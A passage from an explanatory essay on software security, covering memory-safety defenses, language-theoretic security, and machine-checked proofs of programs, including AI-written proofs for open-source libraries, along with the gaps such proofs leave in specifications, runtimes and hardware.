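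Dullien doubts that some of these defenses will last. Many systems randomize the locations of code and data in memory, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which address to target. But someone who repeatedly attacks the same program may find a technique that works despite the randomness, and can then reuse it. Dullien prefers defenses that detect memory corruption and stop the program quickly, however the attacker planned to use the corruption. Carlini and colleagues similarly expect AI to weaken defenses that only make exploitation tedious. They count memory randomization among the "hard barriers" that remain valuable, although they report that their model got past it by using a second bug to find the locations.

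### Inputs that are too powerful

Attackers program weird machines through the messages they send, so a defender can try to restrict what messages can express. This is the idea behind language-theoretic security, or LangSec. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), treat the valid inputs to a program as a language. The parser, the part of the program that reads incoming messages, has to recognize which ones belong to that language.

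Some languages are harder to recognize than others. A packet with fixed-length fields needs only a parser with a fixed number of states. A format that allows nested brackets needs a parser that can also track the nesting depth. For the most expressive languages, recognition is undecidable. Sassaman and colleagues argue that a programmer who accepts such a format is unknowingly trying to solve an impossible problem. The program's checks will then differ somewhere from what the programmer intended, and attackers can look for those differences.

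Their examples include SQL, the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, and the website runs it as part of a query. Many sites tried to filter out dangerous text with simple patterns, which can't keep track of nesting and so can't recognize SQL properly. SQL later gained recursive queries, which made it Turing-complete, and Sassaman and colleagues consider it hopeless to validate SQL in general. They recommend identifying the small part of SQL that an application needs and using a standard tool to generate a parser for only that part.

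A second problem arises when two programs read the same message differently. Web browsers use certificates to verify a website's identity. Researchers made a certificate that listed several names. The OpenSSL library returned only the first name, Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for two banks further down the list, and Firefox accepted it for any website. An attacker could use such a certificate to impersonate a bank. For simple formats, an algorithm can check whether two parsers' grammars accept exactly the same messages, but for more complex formats this too is undecidable.

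LangSec therefore conflicts with an old rule of Internet design, that programs should be liberal in what they accept from others. The rule helped different systems work together, but Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) argue in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* that misreadings of it helped spread insecurity.

The practical advice seems right, but undecidability probably matters less than the LangSec papers suggest. A database can easily check whether a recursive query is well formed. No algorithm can determine in general what the query will do, but a defender can get around this by refusing some harmless queries, which is how the small subset of SQL works. Simple formats don't prevent every mistake, either. The mail server's password field is about as simple as an input can be, but the programmer still forgot to check its length. A tool that generated the parser from a description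 of the format would have included the check. Sassaman and colleagues acknowledge that a correct parser doesn't make the rest of the system unexploitable.

### Keeping a program within its own memory

A program is memory-safe if it touches only the memory it is allowed to touch. Programs mostly violate this by running past the end of an object, as the mail server did, or by using memory after releasing it, when it may already hold something else. Memory-safe languages such as Rust guard against both. A Rust program checks each position in an array against the array's length, unless the compiler can show that the check is unnecessary. The compiler also tracks which part of the program owns each object and rejects code that might use an object after its release. If a check fails at run time, the program stops before it enters a weird state, so the attacker may crash the server but gets no weird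 machine to program.

These languages usually let programmers switch off the protection in marked sections of code, because software that controls hardware has to handle raw memory addresses. Carlini and colleagues' model found a bug in one such section of a hypervisor. The bug allowed a system running on the hypervisor to write into the host computer's memory, but the model didn't manage to turn it into a working exploit.

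Capability hardware does similar checking in the processor, so it can protect existing code in unsafe languages such as C. The best-known design is CHERI, a set of extensions to ordinary processors. A normal pointer is just a memory address. CHERI replaces it with a capability, which also records the bounds of the memory it may access. The processor checks these bounds at every access. A program can shrink the bounds but never widen them, and a hidden one-bit tag marks the capability as genuine. If a program tampers with a capability, the processor clears the tag and the capability stops working. If a stray write by the software had corrupted the address in Dullien's linked list, a CHERI processor would have stopped the program when it tried to follow that address.

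A real bug in the FreeBSD operating system resembles the mail server's even more closely. For 17 years, FreeBSD copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space with room for 96. Carlini and colleagues' model found this bug and used it to take full control of the machine. According to the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, a Cambridge researcher tried the first step of the attack on a CHERI version of FreeBSD, and the processor halted the copy before it corrupted any memory.

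Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, examined 439 vulnerabilities in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels and judged which of them CHERI would block:

| Effect of the flaw | Number | Would CHERI block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object's bounds | 94 | Yes |
| Use of an invalid pointer | 60 | Yes |
| Use of memory after its release | 113 | Only with revocation |
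| Use of memory that the program never initialized | 31 | No |
| Access-control violation | 36 | No |
| Other, mostly hangs, crashes, resource leaks and departures from intended behavior | 105 | No |

Revocation means searching memory for old pointers to released objects and disabling them. CHERI would block 61% of these flaws with revocation, but only 35% without it. The CHERI version of FreeBSD doesn't yet have revocation in its kernel, and Li and colleagues aren't sure it can be made fast enough, since kernels allocate and release memory constantly.

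They also compared CHERI with Rust on 234 flaws in Linux device drivers. Rust would block 84% and CHERI with revocation 70%. Rust does better partly because its compiler requires programmers to initialize their data and catches many errors in which two parts of a program use the same object at once. But a mistake in one of Rust's unprotected sections can expose all of memory, whereas CHERI's checks still apply there.

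### When the program writes other programs

Neither approach works well for the part of a web browser that runs code from websites. To run this code faster, browsers use a just-in-time compiler, which translates it into machine instructions as it arrives. Suppose a website's code repeatedly writes to a list. The compiler may leave out the check that a write falls within the list if its analysis indicates that the write always will. If that analysis misses a way for the website to shrink the list just before the write, the resulting instructions will write past the end. A compiler written entirely in safe Rust could still make this error, because Rust checks the compiler's own memory use, not the instructions it produces.

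V8 is the engine that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome. Its developers reported that every Chrome exploit caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages, and that 60% of these vulnerabilities were in V8. They concluded that they should expect corruption and limit how far it can spread.

Their V8 Sandbox sets aside a one-terabyte region (2⁴⁰ bytes) for the objects that websites' code works with. Pointers within the region are stored as 40-bit distances from its start, so an attacker who overwrites one can only make it point somewhere else inside the region. As with Dullien's flat array, this representation limits the harm that corrupted values can do. To reach anything outside, code in the sandbox has to use a number that selects an entry from a protected table. The design assumes that the attacker can already read and write everything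 in the sandbox, and it slows typical workloads by about 1%. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) describes the sandbox as arguably the most widely deployed protection of its type, with billions of users.

An attacker now needs a second bug to escape the sandbox. V8's developers found that most escapes came from code outside the sandbox that trusted data inside it. In one example, the outside code reserved space according to one stored count and then filled it according to another. The two counts had always matched, but an attacker inside the sandbox could change one of them. These second bugs are mostly simple memory errors, which memory-safe languages and similar measures can prevent, so the developers hope the sandbox's boundary will eventually be easier to defend than V8 itself.

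### Trusting messages from the other side

The same weakness appears wherever programmers divide software into isolated components. Isolation limits a compromised component to what it is allowed to access, but the components still have to communicate. An attacker who controls one component can try to make another misuse its own access, which is called a confused deputy attack.

*Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that searches for these flaws. One test examined ImageMagick, an image-processing program that uses a library with a long record of serious vulnerabilities. An existing method puts the library in a separate compartment. However, the library can pass messages back through an ImageMagick function that copies each message to whatever address the library supplies. A compromised library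 could therefore write anywhere in ImageMagick's memory, which would defeat the purpose of isolating the library.

Across 39 ways of dividing up real software, the tool found 629 potential vulnerabilities. Most of the programs' developers hadn't intended these divisions to be security boundaries, so the count is weak evidence about software designed for isolation from the start. But the tool also found flaws in established designs, including the division between the privileged and unprivileged parts of the web server Nginx. It found none in a few interfaces. The number of functions in an interface didn't predict how many flaws it had. The complexity of the objects passing through it mattered more, which fits the LangSec advice to keep messages simple. Fixing the flaws often meant redesigning the interface, because adding a few checks wasn't enough.

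Some vulnerabilities involve neither corrupted memory nor a confused component. Li and colleagues studied one such flaw in the Linux kernel, a missing permission check in a storage driver that let any ordinary user disconnect other people's storage sessions. Every memory access was legitimate, and the driver ran exactly as written. Neither Rust nor CHERI would have blocked any of the seven permission flaws in their comparison. To catch these flaws, someone has to specify who may do what and check the program against that specification.

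## What a machine-checked proof of software establishes

Formal verification can enforce any rule that someone states precisely enough, such as a rule about memory or permissions. It covers every input, even those no tester would think of.

### From specification to checked proof

The work starts with a specification written in a logical language instead of English. For the mail server, it might require that, for every sequence of messages, the server sends part of a user's mailbox over a connection only if that user's password arrived earlier on the same connection.

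The second ingredient is the program, along with a mathematical model of what its instructions do. In the model, for instance, a 32-bit addition might discard anything that doesn't fit in 32 bits. The theorem is that if the instructions behave as modeled, the program does only what the specification allows.

Somebody then has to write a proof of the theorem in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), which breaks the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a short list of logical rules.

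Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The halting problem doesn't prevent checking, because the checker only has to verify the proof it is given. If nobody finds a proof, the program's security remains unknown.

Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, either, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If the checker rejects a model's proof, the model has to try again.

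The checker could have a bug, and a model that tries thousands of proofs might find one that exploits it. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) notes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind. Running several independently written checkers on the same proof helps. According to slides from Lean (2026), disagreements between checkers expose bugs that no single checker would catch.

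### Proving a bounds check

Suppose messages to the mail server contain four-byte numbers, which the server reads with the function below. `buf` is the message, `n` is its length in bytes and `i` is the position to read from. Both `n` and `i` are 32-bit numbers from 0 to 2³² − 1.

```
read4(buf, n, i):
    if i + 4 > n:  return error
    return buf[i], buf[i+1], buf[i+2], buf[i+3]
```

A precondition is what must be true when a function starts, and a postcondition is what must be true when it finishes. For this function they are:

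- **Precondition:** the program is entitled to read the n bytes from buf[0] to buf[n−1].
- **Postcondition:** the function has read nothing outside those n bytes. If i + 4 ≤ n, it has returned the four bytes starting at position i, and otherwise it has returned an error.

A proof seems easy. The function reaches its last line only if i + 4 ≤ n, so the last byte it reads, at position i + 3, is no later than position n − 1.

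But the checker would reject this proof, because the postcondition uses ordinary addition, while the program's addition wraps around at 2³². If i is 4,294,967,294, two less than 2³², the program's sum is 2. Because 2 is not greater than 100, the function would then read memory about four billion bytes past the start of a 100-byte message. A tester who tried positions 0, 50, 96, 97 and 1,000 would have seen the correct result every time.

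Subtracting instead of adding fixes the problem:

```
read4(buf, n, i):
    if n < 4:      return error
    if i > n - 4:  return error
    return buf[i], buf[i+1], buf[i+2], buf[i+3]
```

The proof now goes case by case:

1. Suppose n < 4. The function reads nothing and returns an error. This is correct, because i is at least 0, so i + 4 is at least 4 and therefore greater than n.
2. Suppose n ≥ 4 and i > n − 4. The subtraction can't wrap around, because n is at least 4. The function reads nothing and returns an error, which is correct because i + 4 > n.
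3. Suppose n ≥ 4 and i ≤ n − 4. Then i + 3 ≤ n − 1, so all four positions are between 0 and n − 1, and the precondition entitles the program to read them. None of the additions wraps around, because n − 1 is less than 2³². The function returns the four bytes starting at i, as it should.

This covers all 2⁶⁴ combinations of n and i. Testing them one by one, at a billion per second, would take almost 600 years.

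The function's caller has to ensure that the precondition holds. If the server passes the length that the sender claims, instead of counting the bytes that arrived, the precondition may be false, and then the proof guarantees nothing about that call. The Heartbleed bug, which exposed the memory of a large share of the web's secure servers until 2014, came from trusting a claimed length. A proof about the whole server has to show that the precondition holds at every call.

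Loops are harder because they can repeat any number of times. The proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first repetition and remains true after each one. For a loop that reads through a message, the invariant might be "the position is never greater than n". The sets that settled most of the Busy Beaver machines worked in the same way. Software can find some invariants automatically. But *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the developers of Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, says that programmers often still have to supply them and that most have never learned how.

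### An operating-system kernel with a proof

The best-known verified program is seL4, one of Koppel's examples of an unhackable system. It is a microkernel, a very small operating-system kernel that divides up memory, passes messages between programs and enforces their permissions. Everything else, including device drivers, runs outside the kernel with fewer privileges.

A team led by Gerwin Klein at the Australian research center NICTA finished the main proof in 2009. They wrote a specification of what each kernel operation does, without saying how, and proved that the kernel's C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. This property, called functional correctness, is much stronger than never crashing. It implies that the kernel never overruns a buffer or gets stuck in an endless loop, since the specification allows neither.

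The kernel had 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day's work for each line of C. Nearly half of the effort went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, but the rest was still far more than the roughly two person-years spent designing and writing the kernel.

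Testing and ordinary use had revealed 16 bugs in the C code before the proof revealed another 144. None of them was a flaw in the underlying algorithms, probably because the team had already proved a detailed design correct before verifying the C.

The 2009 proof took for granted the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code. Researchers later removed some of these assumptions and proved more about the kernel:

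- In 2011 they proved integrity, which means that a program can't change data without permission.
- In 2013 they proved confidentiality, which means that a program can't learn data it has no permission to read, except through channels such as timing that the model leaves out.
- Also in 2013, they showed that the compiled machine code matches the C, so the compiler no longer had to be trustworthy.

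The first proofs were for ARM processors. Researchers have since proved functional correctness for RISC-V and 64-bit Intel processors, though they haven't proved every property on every processor.

The designers made this easier by choosing a variant of Jones, Lipton and Snyder's permission system, whose safety an algorithm can quickly decide.

Keles points out that the verified kernel seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert have both had bugs. Keles would like people to say which properties of a program have been proved instead of calling it "formally verified".

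### Attacking a helicopter

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried out seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start of the program, a skilled attacker could have taken it over fairly easily. The developers then rebuilt its software, using seL4 to isolate the components on its mission computer from one another.

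In 2015 DARPA gave a team of professional hackers six weeks to attack the helicopter. The hackers started with control of a less critical part of the onboard computer system. They tried to reach the flight controls from there, or at least to disrupt the flight, and failed. Carstens and Forscey write in Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* that experienced hackers with direct, privileged access to software almost always find a way in.

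In a second trial in 2017, rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer while the helicopter flew itself around some hills in Arizona. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter continued safely, and the safety pilot on board didn't have to touch the controls.

Most of the software on board had no proof of correctness, so HACMS suggests that a small verified core can protect a much larger system. This is encouraging because nobody had verified anything as large as the whole system. HACMS is weaker evidence about security against a much more capable attacker, because the human experts' six weeks of failure is a test result, and another attacker might have found something they missed. Only the proofs about seL4 apply to attackers smarter than the ones DARPA hired.

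### Turning tests into proofs for 123 libraries

Klein's team designed seL4 with verification in mind, but most programmers don't work that way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 ordinary open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

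The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to part of the library.

A fuzz test contains an implicit specification: the program shouldn't crash on any input. A fuzzer can check this only for the inputs it tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem proved that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that stops the program if something the programmer relied on is false). Testing could not cover all these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

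Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks and succeeded for 239 entry points. The theorems are about machine code, so a bug in the compiler can't invalidate them. The code is for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions.

Smith (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and Keles puts them at a billion. Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof and works out to about 750,000 lines per entry point. The length doesn't show that these theorems were harder, because a proof about machine code has to deal with many more small steps than a proof about C. An AI also has little reason to be brief if only a checker will read the result.

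Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years, even though OSS-Fuzz exists to find such bugs. Fuzzing can miss bugs like the one in the first version of `read4` because a fuzzer might never try any of the four positions that cause trouble, but nobody can complete the proof without dealing with them.

Anthropic invited others to verify the work. The published material includes the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications for some programs that Claude couldn't prove correct, so the 239 entry points are the successes from a longer list.

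The guarantee covers only the code that the entry points run, and the same library may have bugs elsewhere. It also doesn't establish that the output is correct. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square could satisfy the theorem, and so could a driver with a missing permission check.

The proofs also assume a simplified environment in which each program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. Most people also use glibc, the standard collection of basic routines on Linux, but the proofs used musl, a simpler alternative.

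The security firms Zellic and V12 are working on formal verification of x86 binaries. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, illustrates how much harder this is than for RISC-V. In musl on RISC-V, the routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The glibc version for the team's x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and glibc calls it before the user's program starts.

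The project began in mid-September, and by the end of October the team had a proof covering runs of one x86 program from launch to exit. The program was single-threaded with its libraries built in, and the proof assumes one specific processor. But such quick progress suggests that handling the remaining differences from ordinary computers is mostly a matter of more work.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from a project at Google DeepMind, proved much stronger properties of a single library, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal messaging app. The proofs cover the code as compiled for the ARM processors found in most phones. They show, for example, that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after a theft. Like nearly all cryptography, these guarantees depend on certain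 mathematical problems being as hard as they look. Earlier researchers had proved such properties of encryption protocols on paper, but never for the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the Signal library. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that specify the software and model the processor, which an AI agent helped write under human guidance. The checker would reject a proof that contained a mistake, but a mistake in the specifications or the processor model could make the theorems meaningless.

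### Why the defender needn't foresee the attack

A specification does not have to list every way to inject code into a program, even though there are many and attackers keep inventing more. People often say that security favors attackers because an attacker has to find only one way in, while the defender has to anticipate all of them.

*Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, an essay that draws on ideas familiar to researchers in the field, argues that it needn't list any. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* reasons roughly as follows:

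1. Take any specification that forbids at least one thing the computer could do. Call that thing BAD.
2. Suppose that somebody has proved that the program meets this specification for every input.
3. Now suppose that some input would let an attacker run code of their choice inside the program.
4. The attacker could choose code that does BAD.
5. The program would then violate its specification, which contradicts the proof. So no such input exists.

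The essay's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might require the correct sum, or only that every output be positive. Meeting either specification rules out code injection, because an attacker who could run any code could make the service return zero.

The same reasoning makes the Anthropic and Theorem result stronger than it looks. The theorems aren't about attackers, but they show that no input under 64 MB can crash these programs. Somebody who took control of one of the programs could crash it, so nobody can take control through those inputs, at least on a computer that behaves like the model.

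The essay extends the argument to attacks that don't inject code. If an attacker could overwrite a system's stored data or distort its sensor readings, either the data didn't matter or the attacker could use it to violate the specification. Another example is a shopping agent with a bug that makes it keep repeating the last order. This violates the rule "only place orders the user has approved". It also violates the much looser rule "never exceed the user's credit limit", because a proof has to cover the case where the repeated order is enormous.

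The weak point is step 4, which assumes that the attacker gains enough control to do BAD. Many exploits give the attacker much less control. Suppose the adding service keeps its owner's PIN in memory, and a bug makes it return the PIN when an attacker sends one strange request. The service still meets the looser specification, because the PIN is a positive number. The stricter specification would have ruled this out, because the PIN isn't the right sum.

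Or suppose a separate filter replaces every output below 1 with 1. The whole system then meets the looser specification even if an attacker runs arbitrary code behind the filter. A weak specification therefore gives the defender a valuable guarantee for little effort, but it doesn't replace a specification of what the program should do.

An attacker's intelligence makes no difference within the scope of a proof, because the theorem covers every input the attacker could choose. The definition of maximum achievable security includes a maximum over all attacks. Nobody can list all attacks, but a proof puts a limit on that maximum without a list. For example, no future AI model will find a position i that makes the corrected `read4` read outside its message, as long as the precondition holds and the processor subtracts correctly.

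### The falling price of proof

At seL4's rate of half a day per line, verifying ten million lines of C would take about 23,000 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the program's size. CompCert needed eight lines of proof for every line of the compiler, according to the Dafny paper. Because verification took so much work, people reserved it for small, critical components.

Several recent comparisons show how quickly this has changed:

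- In July 2025 it took four person-weeks to prove by hand that a blockchain's users could always pay their transaction fees. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* says it would now be no surprise if AI agents did over 95% of that proof automatically.
- In February 2026 Theorem reported using AI to translate 1,276 statements from a logic textbook from Rocq into Lean, with verified results. This took about two person-days, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. A textbook translation is easier than a proof about an unfamiliar program, however, and the 350-fold speedup depends on the estimate.

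Galois based its argument that AI would allow verification to scale largely on AI's success in pure mathematics. The results for Signal and the 123 libraries are more direct evidence because they concern software that people use.

The human labor needed has probably fallen much further than the total cost, since producing 180 million lines of proof takes a lot of computing. The comparison with seL4 is also uneven, because the proofs for the 123 libraries establish far less about each program than functional correctness would. But computing gets cheaper, and a finished proof adds nothing to a program's running time and may even reduce it. If a proof shows that the server never calls `read4` with a bad position, the programmer can delete the check.

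Software is also easier to keep verified as it changes when proofs take little effort to write. With an older kind of automated verification, small edits to a program often broke the proof, according to the slides from Lean, and an expert might have to spend days repairing it. An AI could write a new proof instead.

People still have to decide what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and models and choosing the right assumptions. The Signal proofs rely on 26,000 trusted lines, about three times as many as in seL4's entire C code. Reviewing them carefully takes a lot of work, although much of the processor model should be reusable for other programs.

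All this makes the defensibility hypothesis more plausible, especially the part about reachability. A builder who couldn't prove a program secure used to have little choice but to ship it anyway or spend years on it. Now an AI can propose a program and a proof together and, if the proof fails, rewrite the program and try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI-generated code with a machine-checked proof than handwritten code.

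The effort of proof already looks manageable for code that reads files and messages, where the main requirement is never to crash or corrupt memory. Proving functional correctness for something as large as a web browser is still far off, and would require a precise description of everything a browser should do, which nobody has written.

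## What lies outside the proof: specifications, trusted components and hardware

An attacker who can't make a verified program break its specification can still exploit the proof's assumptions. The specification may not match what people want, the software underneath the program may have bugs, and the hardware may behave differently from its mathematical model.

### Correct programs that do the wrong thing

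Researchers in formal methods distinguish the gap between a program and its specification, which a proof closes, from the gap between the specification and the world, which no proof about the program can close.

In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software kept some of the braking systems off while sensors on the landing gear indicated that the plane was in the air. The wheels skimmed over the water, so the sensors kept indicating flight for several seconds after the plane landed. The brakes came on late and the plane overran the runway. The software had followed its specification, but the people who wrote the specification hadn't foreseen a plane that was on the ground with its wheels barely turning.

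Passwords can go wrong in the same way. In 2008 a security check at MIT cracked a computer scientist's 18-character password, "sergeantpepper1967". The password-setting program had silently dropped everything after the eighth character. A mail server with this fault could still meet the specification "open a mailbox only to someone who has sent its password", if "its password" means whatever the server has stored.

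Sometimes nobody thinks of a requirement until an attacker exploits its absence. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* gives the example of a picture-cropping tool that Google added to Android in 2018. Five years later, researchers found that the tool marked part of the picture as cropped but left the data in the file. Anyone who received a picture of a bank card with the number cropped out could recover the number.

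Saxe thinks gaps like these will remain even if superintelligent tools look for bugs. Some bugs are mistakes whatever the software is for, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and Saxe expects AI to find and fix these with little human help. But suppose a hospital's rule is that only doctors with US citizenship may see patients' records, and the program also gives access to nurse practitioners with US citizenship. If nobody wrote the rule down, nobody can tell from the code alone whether this is a bug. A superintelligent tool could flag the question, but somebody at the hospital would have to decide.

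Saxe's other reason is that modern programs belong to larger systems, spread across organizations that don't share their code, so nobody can see the whole system. Saxe imagines a theorem that running a file can't leak secrets or gain extra privileges if the file is safe. A program relies on this theorem to run files from trusted websites. If an attacker takes over one of those websites, the theorem is still true but doesn't cover the malicious file.

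A better theorem would not need the assumption. V8's developers treat every website's code as hostile and confine it, and the mail server's specification covers any message anyone could send. A defender who does this doesn't need to see other people's code. But this doesn't help when the defender relies on information from someone else's system being correct. If a medical board's computer wrongly confirms that somebody is a doctor, even a perfectly verified records system will show that person the patients' files.

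### Software that nobody can specify

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that nobody could write a precise, coherent specification for most software. Galois thinks people could verify the GCC compiler within a year if humanity's survival depended on it, though at enormous expense. Even with the same stakes, nobody would know exactly what to prove about a web browser. The systems that can be specified include compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels, which are also where verification has succeeded.

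Galois spent several years trying to specify the PDF document format. PDF readers try to open as many files as possible, so each one repairs faulty files in its own way, and two readers may interpret the same file differently. In a large collection, some files were clearly valid and others clearly malicious, but nobody could classify most of the files. Galois's final specification didn't match existing readers or settle how they should behave.

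Galois expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. This seems too pessimistic about security, because a partial specification can rule out much of what an attacker wants. For example, it's easy to specify that a PDF reader must never write outside its own memory or open any file except the one the user chose, even though nobody can say how it should display every faulty file. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for the 123 libraries relied on a partial specification like this. A defender could also follow the LangSec advice and accept only strictly valid PDFs, but would then have to reject most of the files in Galois' collection. Rules about who may see what, like the hospital's, are the hardest to specify.

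Even good specifications can contain mistakes. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of experience with HACL*, a cryptographic library whose code Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified source code, from which a compiler generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. They twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. Bugs in the unverified C were more common than these mistakes, although it makes up little more than 1% of the resulting code.

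Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two other cryptographic libraries that use formal verification. Bhargavan, whose company develops libcrux, had written in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the Signal messaging app. The other four were in specifications and proofs. One of these was a wrong constant, which a proof can't catch if the specification contains it too. Tests can catch some of these mistakes, because cryptographers publish standard examples with correct answers.

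### The software underneath

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. Ten AI agents used it to write lean-zip, a new version of the compression library zlib, and to prove it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte with lean-zip and then decompressing it returns the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attempt to break lean-zip. The experimenter gave the code to a Claude agent after removing the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files modeled on old zlib vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

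It did find one in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the runtime reserved 23 bytes for data that could be far longer. The first version of `read4` had the same mistake. A 156-byte ZIP file that listed its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes long could trigger the runtime bug, which was in every version of Lean until then.

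The agent also crashed lean-zip with a file that falsely listed the size of its contents as billions of gigabytes. Its archive reader, which no proof covered, tried to reserve that much memory without first checking the file's actual size.

A hundred million failed attempts do not amount to a proof. Saxe recalls Dullien comparing the search for bugs to fishing in a murky lake, where an empty net may only mean that you need a different net. But both bugs were where one would expect them, outside the proof. In 2011, researchers testing the CompCert compiler likewise found bugs in its unverified front end and none in its verified optimization passes.

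The theorem about compression wouldn't have been enough by itself, because it covers only files that lean-zip compressed, and an attacker would send a file that no compressor produced. The verified code probably withstood such files because Lean's type system rules out most memory errors anyway.

Defenders could extend lean-zip's proofs to the archive reader fairly easily. The runtime is harder, because proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime's C++ code is correct. A proof about the whole program's machine code, like those for the 123 libraries, would have to cover the runtime too.

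The proof checker is also part of the trusted computing base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus short proof that Lean accepted. The proof uses a function that extracts part of a text. For a position extremely far past the end, Lean's logical definition of the function gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results imply that an empty text equals a nonempty one, and any statement can be proved from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

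The flaw was not in Lean's core checker. The trick works only in proofs that assume the output of compiled code is correct, and Lean will list this extra assumption on request, so a defender can refuse such proofs. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch within five days.

Some verification projects also have to trust a translator that turns ordinary code into the proof assistant's language. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three kinds of mismatch between Rust programs and their translations by one such tool, hax. If the translation differs from the program, a theorem about the translation may not hold for the program.

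### Flipping bits by reading memory

Proofs about software usually assume that a memory cell keeps its value until the program writes to it. A real memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to refresh it many times a second. Reading one row of cells over and over makes the neighboring rows lose charge faster, and if they lose too much before the next refresh, some of their bits flip.

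A program can change memory it has no permission to write to, just by reading its own memory fast enough. Researchers call this Rowhammer. Attackers often target the tables that the operating system uses to decide which memory belongs to which program.

Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains why existing defenses keep failing. Many memory chips look for rows that programs access suspiciously often and refresh the neighboring rows early. But the chips can track only a few rows at once, and attackers who learn how the tracking works can evade it. *Phoenix*, a paper from the research Google describes, reports bit flips on all 15 of the DDR5 memory devices tested. The attack gave an ordinary program full control of a standard computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds.

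Error correction stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair flipped ones. It works well against accidental flips, and Nvidia recommended it for its graphics cards as a defense against Rowhammer. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, researchers at the University of Toronto have since defeated it on four card models, and an ordinary program could again take over the whole computer.

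These attacks require a program already running on the target machine. *GPUThor* (Root, 2026), an article for the security company Kaspersky, describes such attacks as complex and largely theoretical. That may be right about today's criminals, but much of the difficulty comes from the expertise the attacks require, which a much more capable attacker would have.

Google helped design a defense that counts accesses to every memory row and alerts the system if any count gets too high, so attackers can't hide by spreading their accesses over many rows. The memory industry has approved it as a standard, though Google reported that existing DDR5 computers didn't support it. The defense depends on knowing how many accesses a row can tolerate, which people can learn only by measuring real chips.

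### Reading a secret without returning it

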